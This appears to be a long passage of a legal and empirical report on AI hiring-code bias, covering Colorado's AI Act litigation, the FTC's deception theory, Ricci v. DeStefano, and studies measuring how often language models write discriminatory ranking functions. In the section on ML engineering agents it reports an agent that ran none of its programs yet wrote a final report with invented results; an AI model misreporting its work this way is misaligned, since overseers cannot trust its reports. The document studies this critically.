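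Three days later the court approved an agreement that xAI and the attorney general had jointly proposed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the terms. The attorney general may not enforce the act, or any replacement passed in the same session, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The court did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

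The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, dropped the duty that both xAI and the Justice Department had attacked. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit was nevertheless still pending in October and that the attorney general still could not enforce the law. The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but nobody will be able to enforce its notice and documentation duties unless the court has ruled by then.

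The truce binds only the attorney general. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the new act's section on dividing fault between developers and deployers would apply to such suits from January. That section is the part of the new act that the FTC objects to.

### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC reasons that AI companies promote their systems as accurate, so customers expect the best answer a system can give. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal therefore misleads those customers, and section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. In the FTC's view, a state law does not excuse this, because a state cannot require what federal law forbids. The FTC (2026)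 said in its announcement that Colorado "appears to coerce companies" into changing what their models produce.

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that the FTC's proposal does not cover hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of their technical limits. One of the FTC's examples of deception is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. A company can avoid deceiving users by telling them clearly and repeatedly that it puts another goal ahead of accuracy, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

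The FTC acknowledges that Colorado narrowed its law. It still thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because the liability provisions put "pressure" on developers to change outputs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). That pressure is slight for generated code, because the law probably does not cover a developer whose model only writes a ranking function. It is greater for a company whose model scores résumés or whose AI agent rejects applicants.

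Suppose a developer trains its model never to use employment gaps in ranking functions, tells nobody, and advertises the model's code as the most accurate on the market. If gaps do predict sales, a recruiter who asked for the best ranking got a worse one under false pretenses. The FTC's theory is reasonable in that case, and it would be equally reasonable if the developer had hidden a commercial motive.

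But the theory applies only if the developer suppresses an accurate output. A line of code that deducts ten points for an employment gap is an untested guess about who sells well, not an established fact like Paris being the capital of France. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues more broadly that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for an AI system. Sometimes the biased output is the inaccurate one. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications.

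Customers' expectations are also open to dispute. An employer that asks for a ranking function presumably wants one it can lawfully use. The FTC itself concedes, as the ACLU points out, that reasonable consumers don't expect an AI system to produce content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect. If unlawful discrimination is unprotected conduct, a model that leaves it out of the code is doing what the customer expected.

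Opposition came from the right as well. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law group, argues that the government cannot police facts without policing opinions, and that forcing a company to post a disclaimer also violates free speech (WLF, 2026). This is awkward for the administration because the reasoning is close to xAI's, and if the Constitution protects Grok's answers from Colorado, it should protect a rival's answers from the FTC.

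The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is also open to doubt. PPC Land describes the test as whether a company could obey both laws, and the FTC's disclosure option suggests that it could, by changing the output and disclosing the change. Courts also set aside state laws that obstruct a federal purpose. That may be the FTC's better argument, but no court has yet applied either test to this theory.

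The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC has not issued a final statement. McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law* advises companies that the proposal does not change Colorado's law or their duties under it. The proposal may still influence developers. Arnold & Porter tell them to be ready to show that they changed a model's outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons, and a cautious developer might prefer not to make the change at all.

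### The firefighters' exam in New Haven

The claim that adjusting results is itself discrimination has more support in case law. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. It had 15 vacancies, and no Black candidate scored high enough to fill one. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued. The lead plaintiff, Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 on books and on having someone read them onto tape.

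In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. The city had discarded the exam results because of the candidates' race, which was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. New Haven had little evidence beyond the statistics showing a racial disparity in the results. Its exam designers had studied the jobs in detail, and the city could not point to an equally good exam with less disparate impact that it had refused to use.

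Justice Kennedy wrote for the Court that Title VII lets an employer consider, "before administering a test or practice", how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. But the employer may not set the criteria, let people compete under them, and then cancel the results because of the race of those who succeeded.

Timing therefore matters for the recruiting office. The office can compare two ranking functions on last year's applicants, see that the skills test passes more women than the gap penalty, and adopt the test before the next vacancy opens. That fits the Court's description of lawful design. But if it runs the gap penalty on this year's 400 applicants, sees that the top 20 are nearly all men, and switches functions to change the list, it has done something close to what New Haven did.

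The company would still have a better defense than New Haven had, because nobody has studied whether gaps predict sales and a less harmful alternative is available. The applicants also have a weaker complaint than Ricci did, since they never knew the criteria and did not spend months preparing for them. However, a man who was on the first list but not the second can show exactly what he lost because of the switch, especially if the company has kept both functions.

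### Choosing a rule with its effects in view

Scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* limits changes to an algorithm already in use. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues read it as a warning against correcting an algorithm after it has run, and preferred to build fairness in beforehand. Pauline Kim replied the same year, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, that *Ricci* concerned the loss of results that particular people had already earned. In Kim's reading, an employer may audit an algorithm it already uses and, if it finds a problem, change the algorithm for future applicants.

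Kim went further in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that using race in design does not always discriminate against white people and so does not always need to be justified. In Kim's view, other scholars had wrongly assumed that it does when they tried to justify race-conscious design under affirmative action law. Jason Bent, for example, concluded in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that the law left some room for it. Building an algorithm involves many choices, such as which outcome to predict and which records to trust, and a designer can consider race in making them without treating any applicant differently. The company's first draft is also not a neutral measure of merit, and white applicants have no right to have the company keep it.

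An older case supports Kim. Nassau County, New York, gave more than 25,000 candidates a police exam with 25 sections. Its experts then chose nine sections to count, partly because that combination disadvantaged Black candidates less. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld this because the county scored everyone on the same nine sections. It is uncertain, though, whether the court's approval of choosing the sections after the exam survives *Ricci*.

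Opponents reply that a rule can apply equally to everyone and still have a discriminatory purpose. If the company dropped the gap penalty only because too many men were passing, then it changed the rule because of sex. With only 20 interviews to give, choosing a rule because it helps women also means choosing it because fewer men get through. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at most universities, Chief Justice Roberts repeated an old warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion extends this reasoning to disparate-impact liability as a whole.

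The company can weaken this objection by applying its test in both directions. If it reviews any function that passes one sex at less than four-fifths of the other's rate, it would also have reviewed a function that favored women by that much. Under Title VII, courts also ask whether an employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, and no employer can identify one without comparing results by group. An opponent has to argue that Congress could not lawfully ask for that comparison, or that employers may make it only after someone sues.

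Federal appeals courts have so far sided more with Kim's position, but in cases about schools. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school, partly to admit a more diverse class. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent. An appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. That refusal set no precedent, so the question remains open.

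Trained predictors make it harder. A programmer can tell the computer to choose the weights *w* that minimize

error(*w*) + *λ* × gap(*w*)

where the error measures how badly the formula predicts past sales, the gap is the difference between men's and women's average scores, and *λ* sets how much accuracy the programmer will give up to shrink the gap. With *λ* at zero, only accuracy counts. The finished formula never reads anyone's sex and treats every applicant alike, so it would pass the trait-swapping check. Yet the computer used sex to choose every weight. Kim's distinction gives the programmer an argument that this is design, while an opponent would call it a preference for women spread thinly over the whole formula. An employer that wants to stay clear of the dispute can build several formulas without the gap term and choose among those that predict equally well.

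### Three changes to a ranking function

People who complain that fairness rules distort AI systems often run together three changes that are quite different in code:

```python
inputs.remove("sex")          # delete the trait

score = skills_test           # replace the gap penalty

if applicant["sex"] == "female":
    score = score + 10        # add points by group
```

Removing sex from the data can make a predictor less accurate. Suppose a company has 200 salespeople, half of them women, and 60 per cent of those without employment gaps meet their targets. Among those with gaps, 4 of the 10 men and 18 of the 30 women meet theirs, or 40 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. A formula that doesn't use sex would be based on the combined rate of 55 per cent and would mark down everyone with a gap slightly, which is unfair to the women and generous to the men. The most accurate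 formula would penalize gaps for men only.

The Los Angeles pension case established that Title VII forbids that formula, however accurate it is. The accuracy argument favors keeping sex in the formula, while the equal treatment argument, which the Justice Department is pressing against Colorado, requires removing it, so nobody can fully satisfy both. A company takes almost no legal risk by deleting the trait, even after using the formula to rank applicants, because the rule was unlawful to begin with.

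Replacing the gap penalty with a skills test distorts the ranking only if the penalty predicts sales better than the test does. If it does, the company can keep the penalty by proving it necessary. The opponents' better point is that a company may abandon a good criterion rather than pay to defend it. That could well happen, especially where validation is expensive. Cheaper validation or clearer standards of proof might solve this without giving up the law. The legal risk of switching to the test is low before the company ranks anyone and rises sharply afterward.

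The objection is right about adding points by group. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, and the same act made it unlawful to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The federal employment service had been ranking people who took its aptitude test only against members of their own racial group, so the same answers earned different scores. A company might argue that its ranking function is not a "test", but it would still have to explain why giving women ten points is not disparate treatment.

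One exception remains from *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let a California county count sex as one factor in promoting a woman when women held none of its 238 skilled craft jobs. But the county had a careful plan, and a recruiter who accepts a model's ten-point bonus does not have one. The Court has since grown more hostile to such preferences. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held unanimously that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

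### Which safeguards the objection reaches

A model developer can respond to the risk of discriminatory code in several ways, most of which neither adjust anyone's result by group nor hide anything from the user.

| What the developer has the model do | Adjusts results by group | Hidden from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to mark down everyone over 50 | No | No |
| Leave sex out of a ranking function | No | Only if the model doesn't mention it |
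| Warn that a gap penalty may screen out women | No | No |
| Add code that counts how many men and women pass | No | No |
| Silently drop every factor on which men and women differ | Arguably | Yes |
| Add points for women | Yes | Depends on what the model tells the user |

A refusal in variant A sacrifices no lawful accuracy and is obvious to the person who asked. A warning in variant C leaves the penalty in place and lets the employer decide whether to test it. *Ricci* and the FTC's theory give little reason to object to the refusal or the warning, though xAI could argue that a state may not compel the warning. Keeping logs of requests and code does not alter any output.

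The objection applies slightly more to leaving sex out by default, since a recruiter who asked for the best ranking may not notice the omission. The model could address this by disclosing the omission in one sentence of its answer. The objection applies fully to a model that changes every ranking function to equalize results without telling the user. Those changes would also be guesswork, because the model has no data on the applicants and cannot determine which factors will separate the men from the women.

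Disclosure can create its own legal risk. If a model replaces the gap penalty and leaves a code comment saying it did so to help women, the FTC should be satisfied, but a rejected man's lawyer would quote that comment in a suit against the employer. A comment saying that nobody has shown that gaps predict sales would be safer, provided that was the reason for the change.

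## How often models write discriminatory code, and what reduces it

The case for having models leave sex out of ranking functions by default depends partly on how often they would otherwise include it. That frequency also matters for liability, because developers can foresee the problem if their models add protected traits to most functions of some kind, while the user looks more responsible if models do so only when pushed. Since 2023, several groups of computer scientists have tried to measure it by asking models for hundreds or thousands of functions and counting the ones that use a protected trait.

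### Ten models and seven datasets

Bui and colleagues ran the experiment closest to variant B. They used seven public datasets, on credit, employee performance, income, insurance charges, reoffending, local crime rates and bar exam results. For each dataset, they wrote 50 versions of a request, listing up to 17 attributes in random order. The lists mixed sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age with ordinary ones such as years of experience and three useless ones: an ID number, a favorite color and a favorite prime number. Some requests asked for if-then rules and others for code that trains a predictor.

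They scored the answers with the Code Bias Score, a measure that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a trait *i*,

CBS*ᵢ* = *Nᵢ* / *N* × 100

where *N* is the number of functions a model wrote and *Nᵢ* is the number that use the trait to reach a result. If a model writes 50 functions to predict employee performance and 40 of them use sex, it scores 80 per cent for sex on that task. A separate AI model read the code and listed the attributes that affected each result. It was right 98 per cent of the time on a sample that one of the researchers had labelled by hand.

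The headline averages differ slightly between the paper's abstract (87.7 per cent for predictors and 59.2 per cent for if-then rules) and its body (88.3 and 58.7 per cent). GPT-5 Mini, the only one of the ten models that users cannot download, scored 79.3 per cent for predictors and 49.9 per cent for rules. Even the lowest score for predictors, from Gemma 3 27B, was 71.2 per cent.

Llama 3.3 70B used 89 per cent of the sensitive attributes but only 11 per cent of the useless ones. Bui and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, but their prompt could also explain it, because it told the models to "only use useful attributes". Age helps predict insurance charges and favorite color does not, so a model that follows the instruction literally will keep age, even where the law prohibits using it.

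Llama 3.3 used sensitive attributes in far fewer of its rules when it was also given a long list of ordinary ones, but the longer list had little effect on its predictors. With five ordinary attributes, it used sensitive ones in 90 per cent of its rules. With 90 ordinary attributes, that fell to 20 per cent. For predictors, the figure only fell from 95 to 93 per cent. A likely reason is that an if-then rule with 90 conditions is impractical to write, while a predictor's list of inputs can include every column.

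The models also seem less likely to write race into a visible rule than to list it as an input. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B made no significant use of race in its rules for predicting income, but included race in 94 per cent of its predictors for the same task.

### Earlier tests and later ones

Liu and colleagues used deliberately provocative requests, such as completing a function named `find_disgusting_people`. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues used ordinary tasks, such as assessing employability. In 2025, Du and colleagues published FairCoder, a set of tasks on hiring, college admission and medical treatment. The same year, Ling and colleagues published Solar, which runs the trait-swapping check on invented people.

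In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) used Solar on SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 tasks covering benefits, university awards, promotions, health programs, licenses, hobbies and occupations. Each task gives the model a Python description of a person, with fields such as gender, religion and degree subject, and asks for a function that makes a yes-or-no decision. In one task, the function had to select people suited to journalism, and one answer accepted anyone with a journalism degree unless they were transgender.

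The researchers tested four older models and counted a working function as biased if it failed the trait-swapping check on any trait. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score at 60.58 per cent, followed by Google's codechat-bison at 40.06, Claude 3 Haiku at 36.33 and CodeLlama 70B at 28.34. These totals overstate the legal problem because they include education and employment status, which employers can mostly use without breaking discrimination law. The scores ranged from 5 to 21 per cent for gender alone and from 4 to 19 per cent for race alone.

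When race affected the result, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favor Black people and codechat-bison tended to favor white people. A developer that tried to cancel the bias by adding points for one group could therefore make it worse.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini on three of the datasets that Bui and colleagues used, with 100 functions for each dataset and type of request. They counted a function as biased only if changing a trait such as sex changed the result for at least 10 per cent of the people in the dataset. They acknowledge that there is no theoretical basis for choosing the right threshold. When GPT-4o could choose its own attributes, sex affected 21 per cent of its credit functions and 78 per cent of its income functions. Age affected 99 per cent of the income functions, and race affected none. Gemini's results were similar.

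The income figures are less alarming than they look, because the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Women earn less than men on average, so sex is relevant to that prediction, and predicting a person's income does not by itself decide anything about them. Granting credit is a decision, so the 21 per cent figure is the better guide to what GPT-4o does when the law forbids using sex.

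Sun and colleagues used FairCoder's tasks to have nine models write functions that score job candidates for 540 occupations. They looked for rules that add or subtract points based on gender, race or age. When the models wrote the code without reasoning first, an average of 42 per cent of the hiring functions contained such a rule for the trait being tested.

| Study | What makes a function biased | Share of functions |
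|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | It uses the trait to reach a result | 88% of predictors, 59% of if-then rules |
| Rabbi and colleagues | It treats two people differently who differ in one trait | 28% to 61%, counting seven traits |
| Chen and colleagues | Changing the trait changes the result for at least 10% of people | 0% to 99% for GPT-4o, depending on the task and trait |
| Sun and colleagues | A rule changes the score by trait | 42% in hiring, without reasoning |

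These percentages measure different things, so it makes no sense to average them or to rank models across the studies. Bui and colleagues would count a function that uses age only to break ties as biased, but Chen and colleagues would not if ties affect 3 per cent of applicants. None of the figures is an impact ratio, so a score of 88 per cent does not show how many women would lose an interview.

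### Asking for fairness, and naming the trait

The cheapest remedy is to add a sentence to the request. Bui and colleagues tried four such instructions on every model except GPT-5 Mini. Averaging their results over the nine models gives these scores:

| Instruction added to the request | Predictors | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 60% |
| Avoid biased code | 90% | 58% |
| Avoid biased code, and think step by step | 82% | 48% |
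| Do not use sensitive attributes | 66% | 47% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes, and think step by step | 58% | 41% |

An employee's request for unbiased code therefore has almost no effect. Telling the model not to use sensitive attributes helps more, but more than half of the predictors still use them. In one case, Llama 3.3 was given that instruction and also told to think first. It left out favorite color and favorite prime number, on the stated grounds that they might not be relevant, but kept race and foreign birth.

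The instruction that worked listed the columns to avoid (race, sex, age, foreign birth, city and region). It cut Llama's score for predictors from 89 to 4 per cent and Qwen2.5 72B's from 79 to 3, but CodeGemma 7B, a much smaller model, only fell from 99 to 76. When Chen and colleagues explained to the model what a protected attribute is, named the relevant one and let the model choose its inputs, the score was zero for every trait in every dataset.

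The models seem to have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it when writing code. When Bui and colleagues showed them finished code and asked whether it used a sensitive attribute, the models recognized such use about as well in predictors as in rules, although they wrote sensitive attributes into predictors far more often.

A function that replaces sex with a penalty for time out of work scores zero for sex bias on these tests, so the score can improve while women are no better off. Neither Bui and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues checked for this.

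Small differences in wording can matter more than the choice of model. Chen and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4o which attributes it would need before showing it the columns. This nearly eliminated sex from the credit functions, where the score fell from 21 to 1 per cent. But in the functions for predicting reoffending, the score for race rose from 7 to 80 per cent. An employee could phrase a request either way without expecting the wording to affect who gets an interview.

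### Whether reasoning helps

The studies disagree about whether models write fairer code if they reason first. Rabbi and colleagues told the models they tested to think step by step and to consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness". GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score rose from 61 to 73 per cent and codechat-bison's from 40 to 56. When they also told the models to act as a fair and impartial developer, Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 36 to 49. Only CodeLlama improved, from 28 to 25. Rabbi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out stereotypes the models learned in training.

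Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Their step-by-step instruction cut the score for sex in GPT-4o's income functions from 78 to 5 per cent, though the score for age fell only from 99 to 89. Both the models and the instructions differed between the studies. Chen and colleagues asked the model which attributes the task needs and which it should avoid. An instruction to think about fairness in general may prompt a model to write conditions about gender and religion that it would otherwise have left out. Nobody has compared the two wordings on the same model.

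Sun and colleagues report that reasoning lowered the share of biased functions from 64 to 40 per cent, averaged over hiring, admissions and medical tasks. Much of that improvement comes from three models whose code got far worse. On an automatic code-quality check scored from 0 to 1, CodeLlama 7B fell from 0.47 to 0.14, Llama 2 13B from 0.80 to 0.27 and Qwen3 32B from 0.83 to 0.47. The researchers counted a program as biased only if they found a rule that changes the score based on a trait, so a broken or unfinished program can pass as fair. For the other six models, the average share of biased functions fell only from 60 to 52 per cent.

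Models that reasoned about fairness sometimes still wrote discriminatory code. One model was writing a function to evaluate candidates for a teacher education program, and its reasoning included a reminder not to disadvantage any group unfairly. Its code then gave an extra point to applicants who were male or who belonged to a racial minority, so an organization that used the function would be discriminating by both sex and race.

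### Finding and repairing biased code

Another approach is to check the code after the model writes it. Chen and colleagues built a loop of three AI agents. One writes the function, a second judges it using a measurement of how many people's results depend on the trait, and a third rewrites it, up to five times. For GPT-4o's income functions, this cut the score for sex from 78 to 4 per cent and for age from 99 to 47. Putting three worked examples in the prompt, without the loop, cut the age score to 6 per cent. Those examples explained how to treat the trait in question, so part of their effect probably came from naming it.

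Rabbi and colleagues also used several AI agents but intervened earlier. Before any code is written, an agent reads the task description and sorts the attributes into those the decision needs and those the code may not use. Anything the description does not clearly call for is forbidden, so nobody has to supply a list of protected traits. Other agents then review and rewrite the code for up to three rounds. The score fell from 48.40 per cent in the first draft to 27.99, 21.87 and finally 16.91, a reduction of 65 per cent. The code also made better use of the attributes the task required.

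Nearly all the remaining bias concerned employment status, while bias on gender and race was below 1 per cent each. The researchers ran this experiment once, on GPT-3.5 Turbo only. But leaving out whatever the task does not require is close to what a careful lawyer would advise, and it does not depend on the model recognizing a trait as sensitive.

Their tests also suggest that giving someone the job of deciding what counts helps. They had a team of AI agents imitate a traditional software project, with a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. The full team scored 24 per cent, which worsened to 37 without the requirements engineer and the tester. When the researchers told every member of the full team to consider fairness, the score worsened from 24 to 31, which they attribute to everyone sharing the responsibility and nobody taking it up. The data don't establish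 that explanation, because with about 294 working functions in each run, the difference could be chance (*z* is about 1.8).

Sun and colleagues intervene in the reasoning instead. They append a fixed sentence to a model's reasoning, noting that the reasoning is biased, and measure how easily the model predicts that sentence:

*ℓ* = −(1/*m*) × Σ log *p*(*qₜ* | reasoning, *q*₁ … *qₜ*₋₁)

Here *q*₁ to *qₘ* are the words of the sentence, and *p* is the probability the model gives each word, given the reasoning and the words before it. If the reasoning is biased, the sentence is a likely continuation, so *ℓ* is low. The researchers train a small add-on to the model to widen the gap in *ℓ* between biased and unbiased reasoning. When *ℓ* falls below a threshold, a second model rewrites the reasoning, and the first model writes its code from the new version.

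On five models, this method cut the share of biased functions from 56 to 9 per cent with almost no loss of quality. But it reduced bias much less on tasks outside its training. On 32 tasks from the Solar benchmark, including housing decisions and public benefits, the share fell only from 60.0 to 54.4 per cent. With 320 programs in each condition, that drop could be due to chance.

A model can also help a person check finished code for bias. Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, gave models a collection of AI-written Python programs and compared their judgments with those of human experts. Gemini caught 96 per cent of the biased code, and 84 per cent of its warnings were right. Qwen3-Coder, which a company can run on its own machines, caught 80 per cent, and 69 per cent of its warnings were right.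 False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in an ordinary office, because the researchers started from a dataset of biased code and most office programs don't judge people.

### Agents that build the whole predictor

*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) reports the experiment closest to variant D, where an AI agent writes and runs the code. The researchers asked two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build a system that detects skin cancer in photographs. Both agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025. Each built the system seven times under each of four instructions, which ranged from a plain request to one that suggested specific techniques for treating skin tones equally.

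About half of the predictors that MLZero built from the plain request used skin tone as an input. MLZero still used skin tone when the researchers told it to be fair toward skin tone. AIDE ignored skin tone until the instruction said how to measure fairness, and it applied fairness techniques in every run only after the researchers suggested them. Even then the results did not become fairer. Predictions for patients with the darkest skin were often close to guesswork. Skin tone can be a legitimate input in medicine, so the experiment is better evidence about how agents respond to instructions than about hiring.

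Richter and colleagues also found that AIDE sometimes failed to run any of the programs it had written, then produced a final report with invented results. They had to patch the software to stop this. A company that relies on an agent's own report that it tested a ranking function for bias could be trusting a test that never took place.

### Newer models and real requests

Most of the models in these studies are small, old or both. Rabbi and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, the nine models Sun and colleagues tested have at most 32 billion parameters, and the most recent model Bui and colleagues tried was GPT-5 Mini. No published experiment appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026, or the coding agents that run on them, on this kind of decision code.

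It is hard to predict how newer models would do. Larger models followed the list of forbidden columns better than CodeGemma 7B did, which suggests that newer ones would too. Without such a list, a model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it uses sensitive attributes. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest used them most, but the one that used them least had 14 billion parameters, not 72 billion. Tech Brew reported that when models made hiring choices directly instead of writing code, newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted ethnic groups into different kinds of jobs more than their predecessors did. A developer that wants to argue that its current model no longer has the problem would have to run the tests and publish the results.

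The requests are also artificial, because in every one of these studies of decision code the researchers gave the model the sensitive attributes. Many American employers keep applicants' race and sex in a separate file that recruiters do not see, though age is harder to keep out because graduation years and employment dates reveal it. A model cannot rank people by a column that is not in the request, so at these employers the greater danger is that the code uses a proxy. The experiments were not designed to detect proxies, so they do not provide an estimate of how often variant C occurs.

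Some code that counts as biased would also be lawful. Federal credit rules let a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as being 62 or older does not count against an applicant. Bui and colleagues include a person's city in their list of sensitive attributes, but no federal employment law protects it. None of their seven tasks is about hiring, and their crime task concerns whole communities rather than individuals.

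Nobody has yet looked for discriminatory functions in code that companies run. Security researchers have started to look for security flaws in such code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of software that AI agents built from people's plain-language descriptions, found that more than a tenth of the applications were live on the public internet. An employer's ranking function is much harder to study because it sits on a recruiter's computer. The laboratory results can show how often a model's code uses a trait, but not how often somebody notices and removes it.

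### The employee's part and the model's

None of the 2026 experiments measured how often a current model refuses variant A, where the employee asks for code that marks down anyone over 50. But Chen and colleagues did test the accidental version, an instruction to use every column. With that instruction, sex discrimination affected 62 per cent of GPT-4o's credit functions, compared with 21 per cent when the model could choose which columns to use. The instruction made little difference to age discrimination, which affected 85 per cent of functions with it and 94 per cent when the model could choose. An employee who told GPT-4o to use every column could fairly be blamed for much of the sex discrimination that followed, but the age discrimination would probably have happened anyway.

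The results make it hard for a developer to claim that it did not expect discriminatory code in variant B, where the employee asks only for a good ranking. The pattern appears in models from several companies, and the researchers have published their requests and code, so a developer could repeat the test on its own model. Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, these results raise the estimated probability of harm, although the true probability also depends on how many employers run the code without reading it.

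The results also suggest that precautions take little effort, which strengthens the case for holding both the employer and the developer responsible for omitting them. In the larger models, adding one sentence that named the columns to avoid removed nearly all of the problem. An employee can type that sentence, but only if they know that a general request for fairness is not enough, which the developer is better placed to find out.

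Variant B most often takes the form of a trait listed among a predictor's inputs, and in that form the rejected applicants have the weaker claim of intentional discrimination. A developer might object that the researchers invited this result by including sex among the columns. The objection is good if the employer keeps such data from its recruiters, but poor if the employee has pasted in a spreadsheet with a column for sex, because that request closely resembles the ones in the experiments.

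## What scholars argue models should do, and whether they can

One sentence in the prompt naming the columns to avoid removed most protected traits from the code that larger models wrote. A model developer could add that sentence to every request for a ranking function, or train its model to behave as if the sentence were there. Scholars who write about fairness in general-purpose models disagree about how much developers should have to do, and hardly any discuss decision code. Most of their arguments concern chatbots, pictures or models that judge people directly, and need some adjustment to apply to a function that an employer runs later.

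### Rules for uses or rules for models

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators should mostly regulate how people use a general-purpose model rather than the model itself. Tools built for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help make decisions about people, so the same rules on fairness and explanation suit all of them. A general-purpose model also writes children's stories and drafts legal documents, which raise different concerns. Its uses share only technical features, such as the computing power used to train it, and these don't show whether a ranking function penalizes women. Wang and colleagues mention coding only as a possible source of security flaws and poor software.

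Wang and colleagues are also wary of holding developers liable for what others do with a model. Courts usually limit liability to harm that the defendant could foresee, and they do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organize by phone. That argument is weaker for hiring code, because the published tests make discrimination easier to foresee. Wang and colleagues would not exempt developers altogether, because a handful of them control systems that everyone else depends on.

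Wang and colleagues expect the rule for companies that supply parts to be hard to apply to AI models. Under that rule, a supplier is normally liable for harm only if the part was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it in. When a business trains a model further for its own purposes, nobody can cleanly separate the original model from the changes. Generated code is easier to trace, because if the recruiting office kept the model's first answer, a court can compare it with the version that rejected the applicants and see who added what.

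Their most useful proposal is to study the whole *risk chain*, the series of steps that leads to a harm, and identify which obstacles along it existing law depends on. Their example is biological weapons, where an attacker needs laboratories and controlled materials as well as knowledge. The same analysis applies to the recruiting office. Ten years ago, an employee who wanted to rank 400 applicants by formula usually needed a programmer or a vendor, which cost money and involved a second person who might have asked why the formula used sex. New York's audit rule and Colorado's documentation duties work best when there is a vendor to arrange the audit or write the documents.

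A general-purpose model removes that obstacle. The employee still has to get the applicants' details and send the rejections, and both steps often go through the company's recruiting software. A rule could require that software to block a list of rejections from an outside program until a test has been done.

Wang and colleagues accept rules about the technology itself only when rules about its use are impractical, the harm is serious and clearly comes from the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They mention in a footnote that governments might one day require language models to filter their outputs for fairness. A legal ban on protected traits in generated code would probably not meet their conditions, because employment law already covers the use and the ban would also stop people from generating code for audits.

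Developers could also obey such a ban without helping anyone. When the European Union restricted crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The law did not cover these methods, which may be no safer. Similarly, a model could comply by never writing the word "sex" but still write code that penalizes employment gaps, which can disadvantage women.

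### Disclosure in place of fixed results

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, also assign developers mostly indirect duties. They reject a general requirement that a model select each group at no less than 80 per cent of any other group's rate, because fairness depends on the setting, which the developer does not know. They warn that removing bias from a model can also remove useful abilities. For example, a model that avoids racist language may be bad at finding old property deeds that barred people from owning a home because of their race.

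Some scholars want developers to study how training choices affect fairness later, and to disclose which companies use their models. They argue that a developer that can't afford this research should disclose more so that outsiders can do it. With such disclosure, auditors could look for people who are rejected repeatedly because many employers, landlords and colleges rely on the same flawed model. These scholars also want companies that deploy a model to report how people use it and to test it before and after release.

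Code generation appears in this argument only as an example of what a company might do with a model internally, and the proposal only partly suits it. A list of business customers would not show that a recruiter had copied Python code from a chat window. But developers have less reason here than elsewhere to plead a lack of context, because a recruiter who asks for a function to rank applicants for a sales job has described the setting in the request. A developer could publish how often its model uses sex, race or age in the code it writes for such requests without knowing anything about its customers.

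### Passing a bias test

A published figure helps only if it measures something legally relevant. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can look fair on a standard measure and still lead to unequal hiring. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social work job and made four copies of each, changing only the name and email address to suggest a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small models summarized the résumés. Another model, acting as a hiring manager, read the summaries and decided whom to interview.

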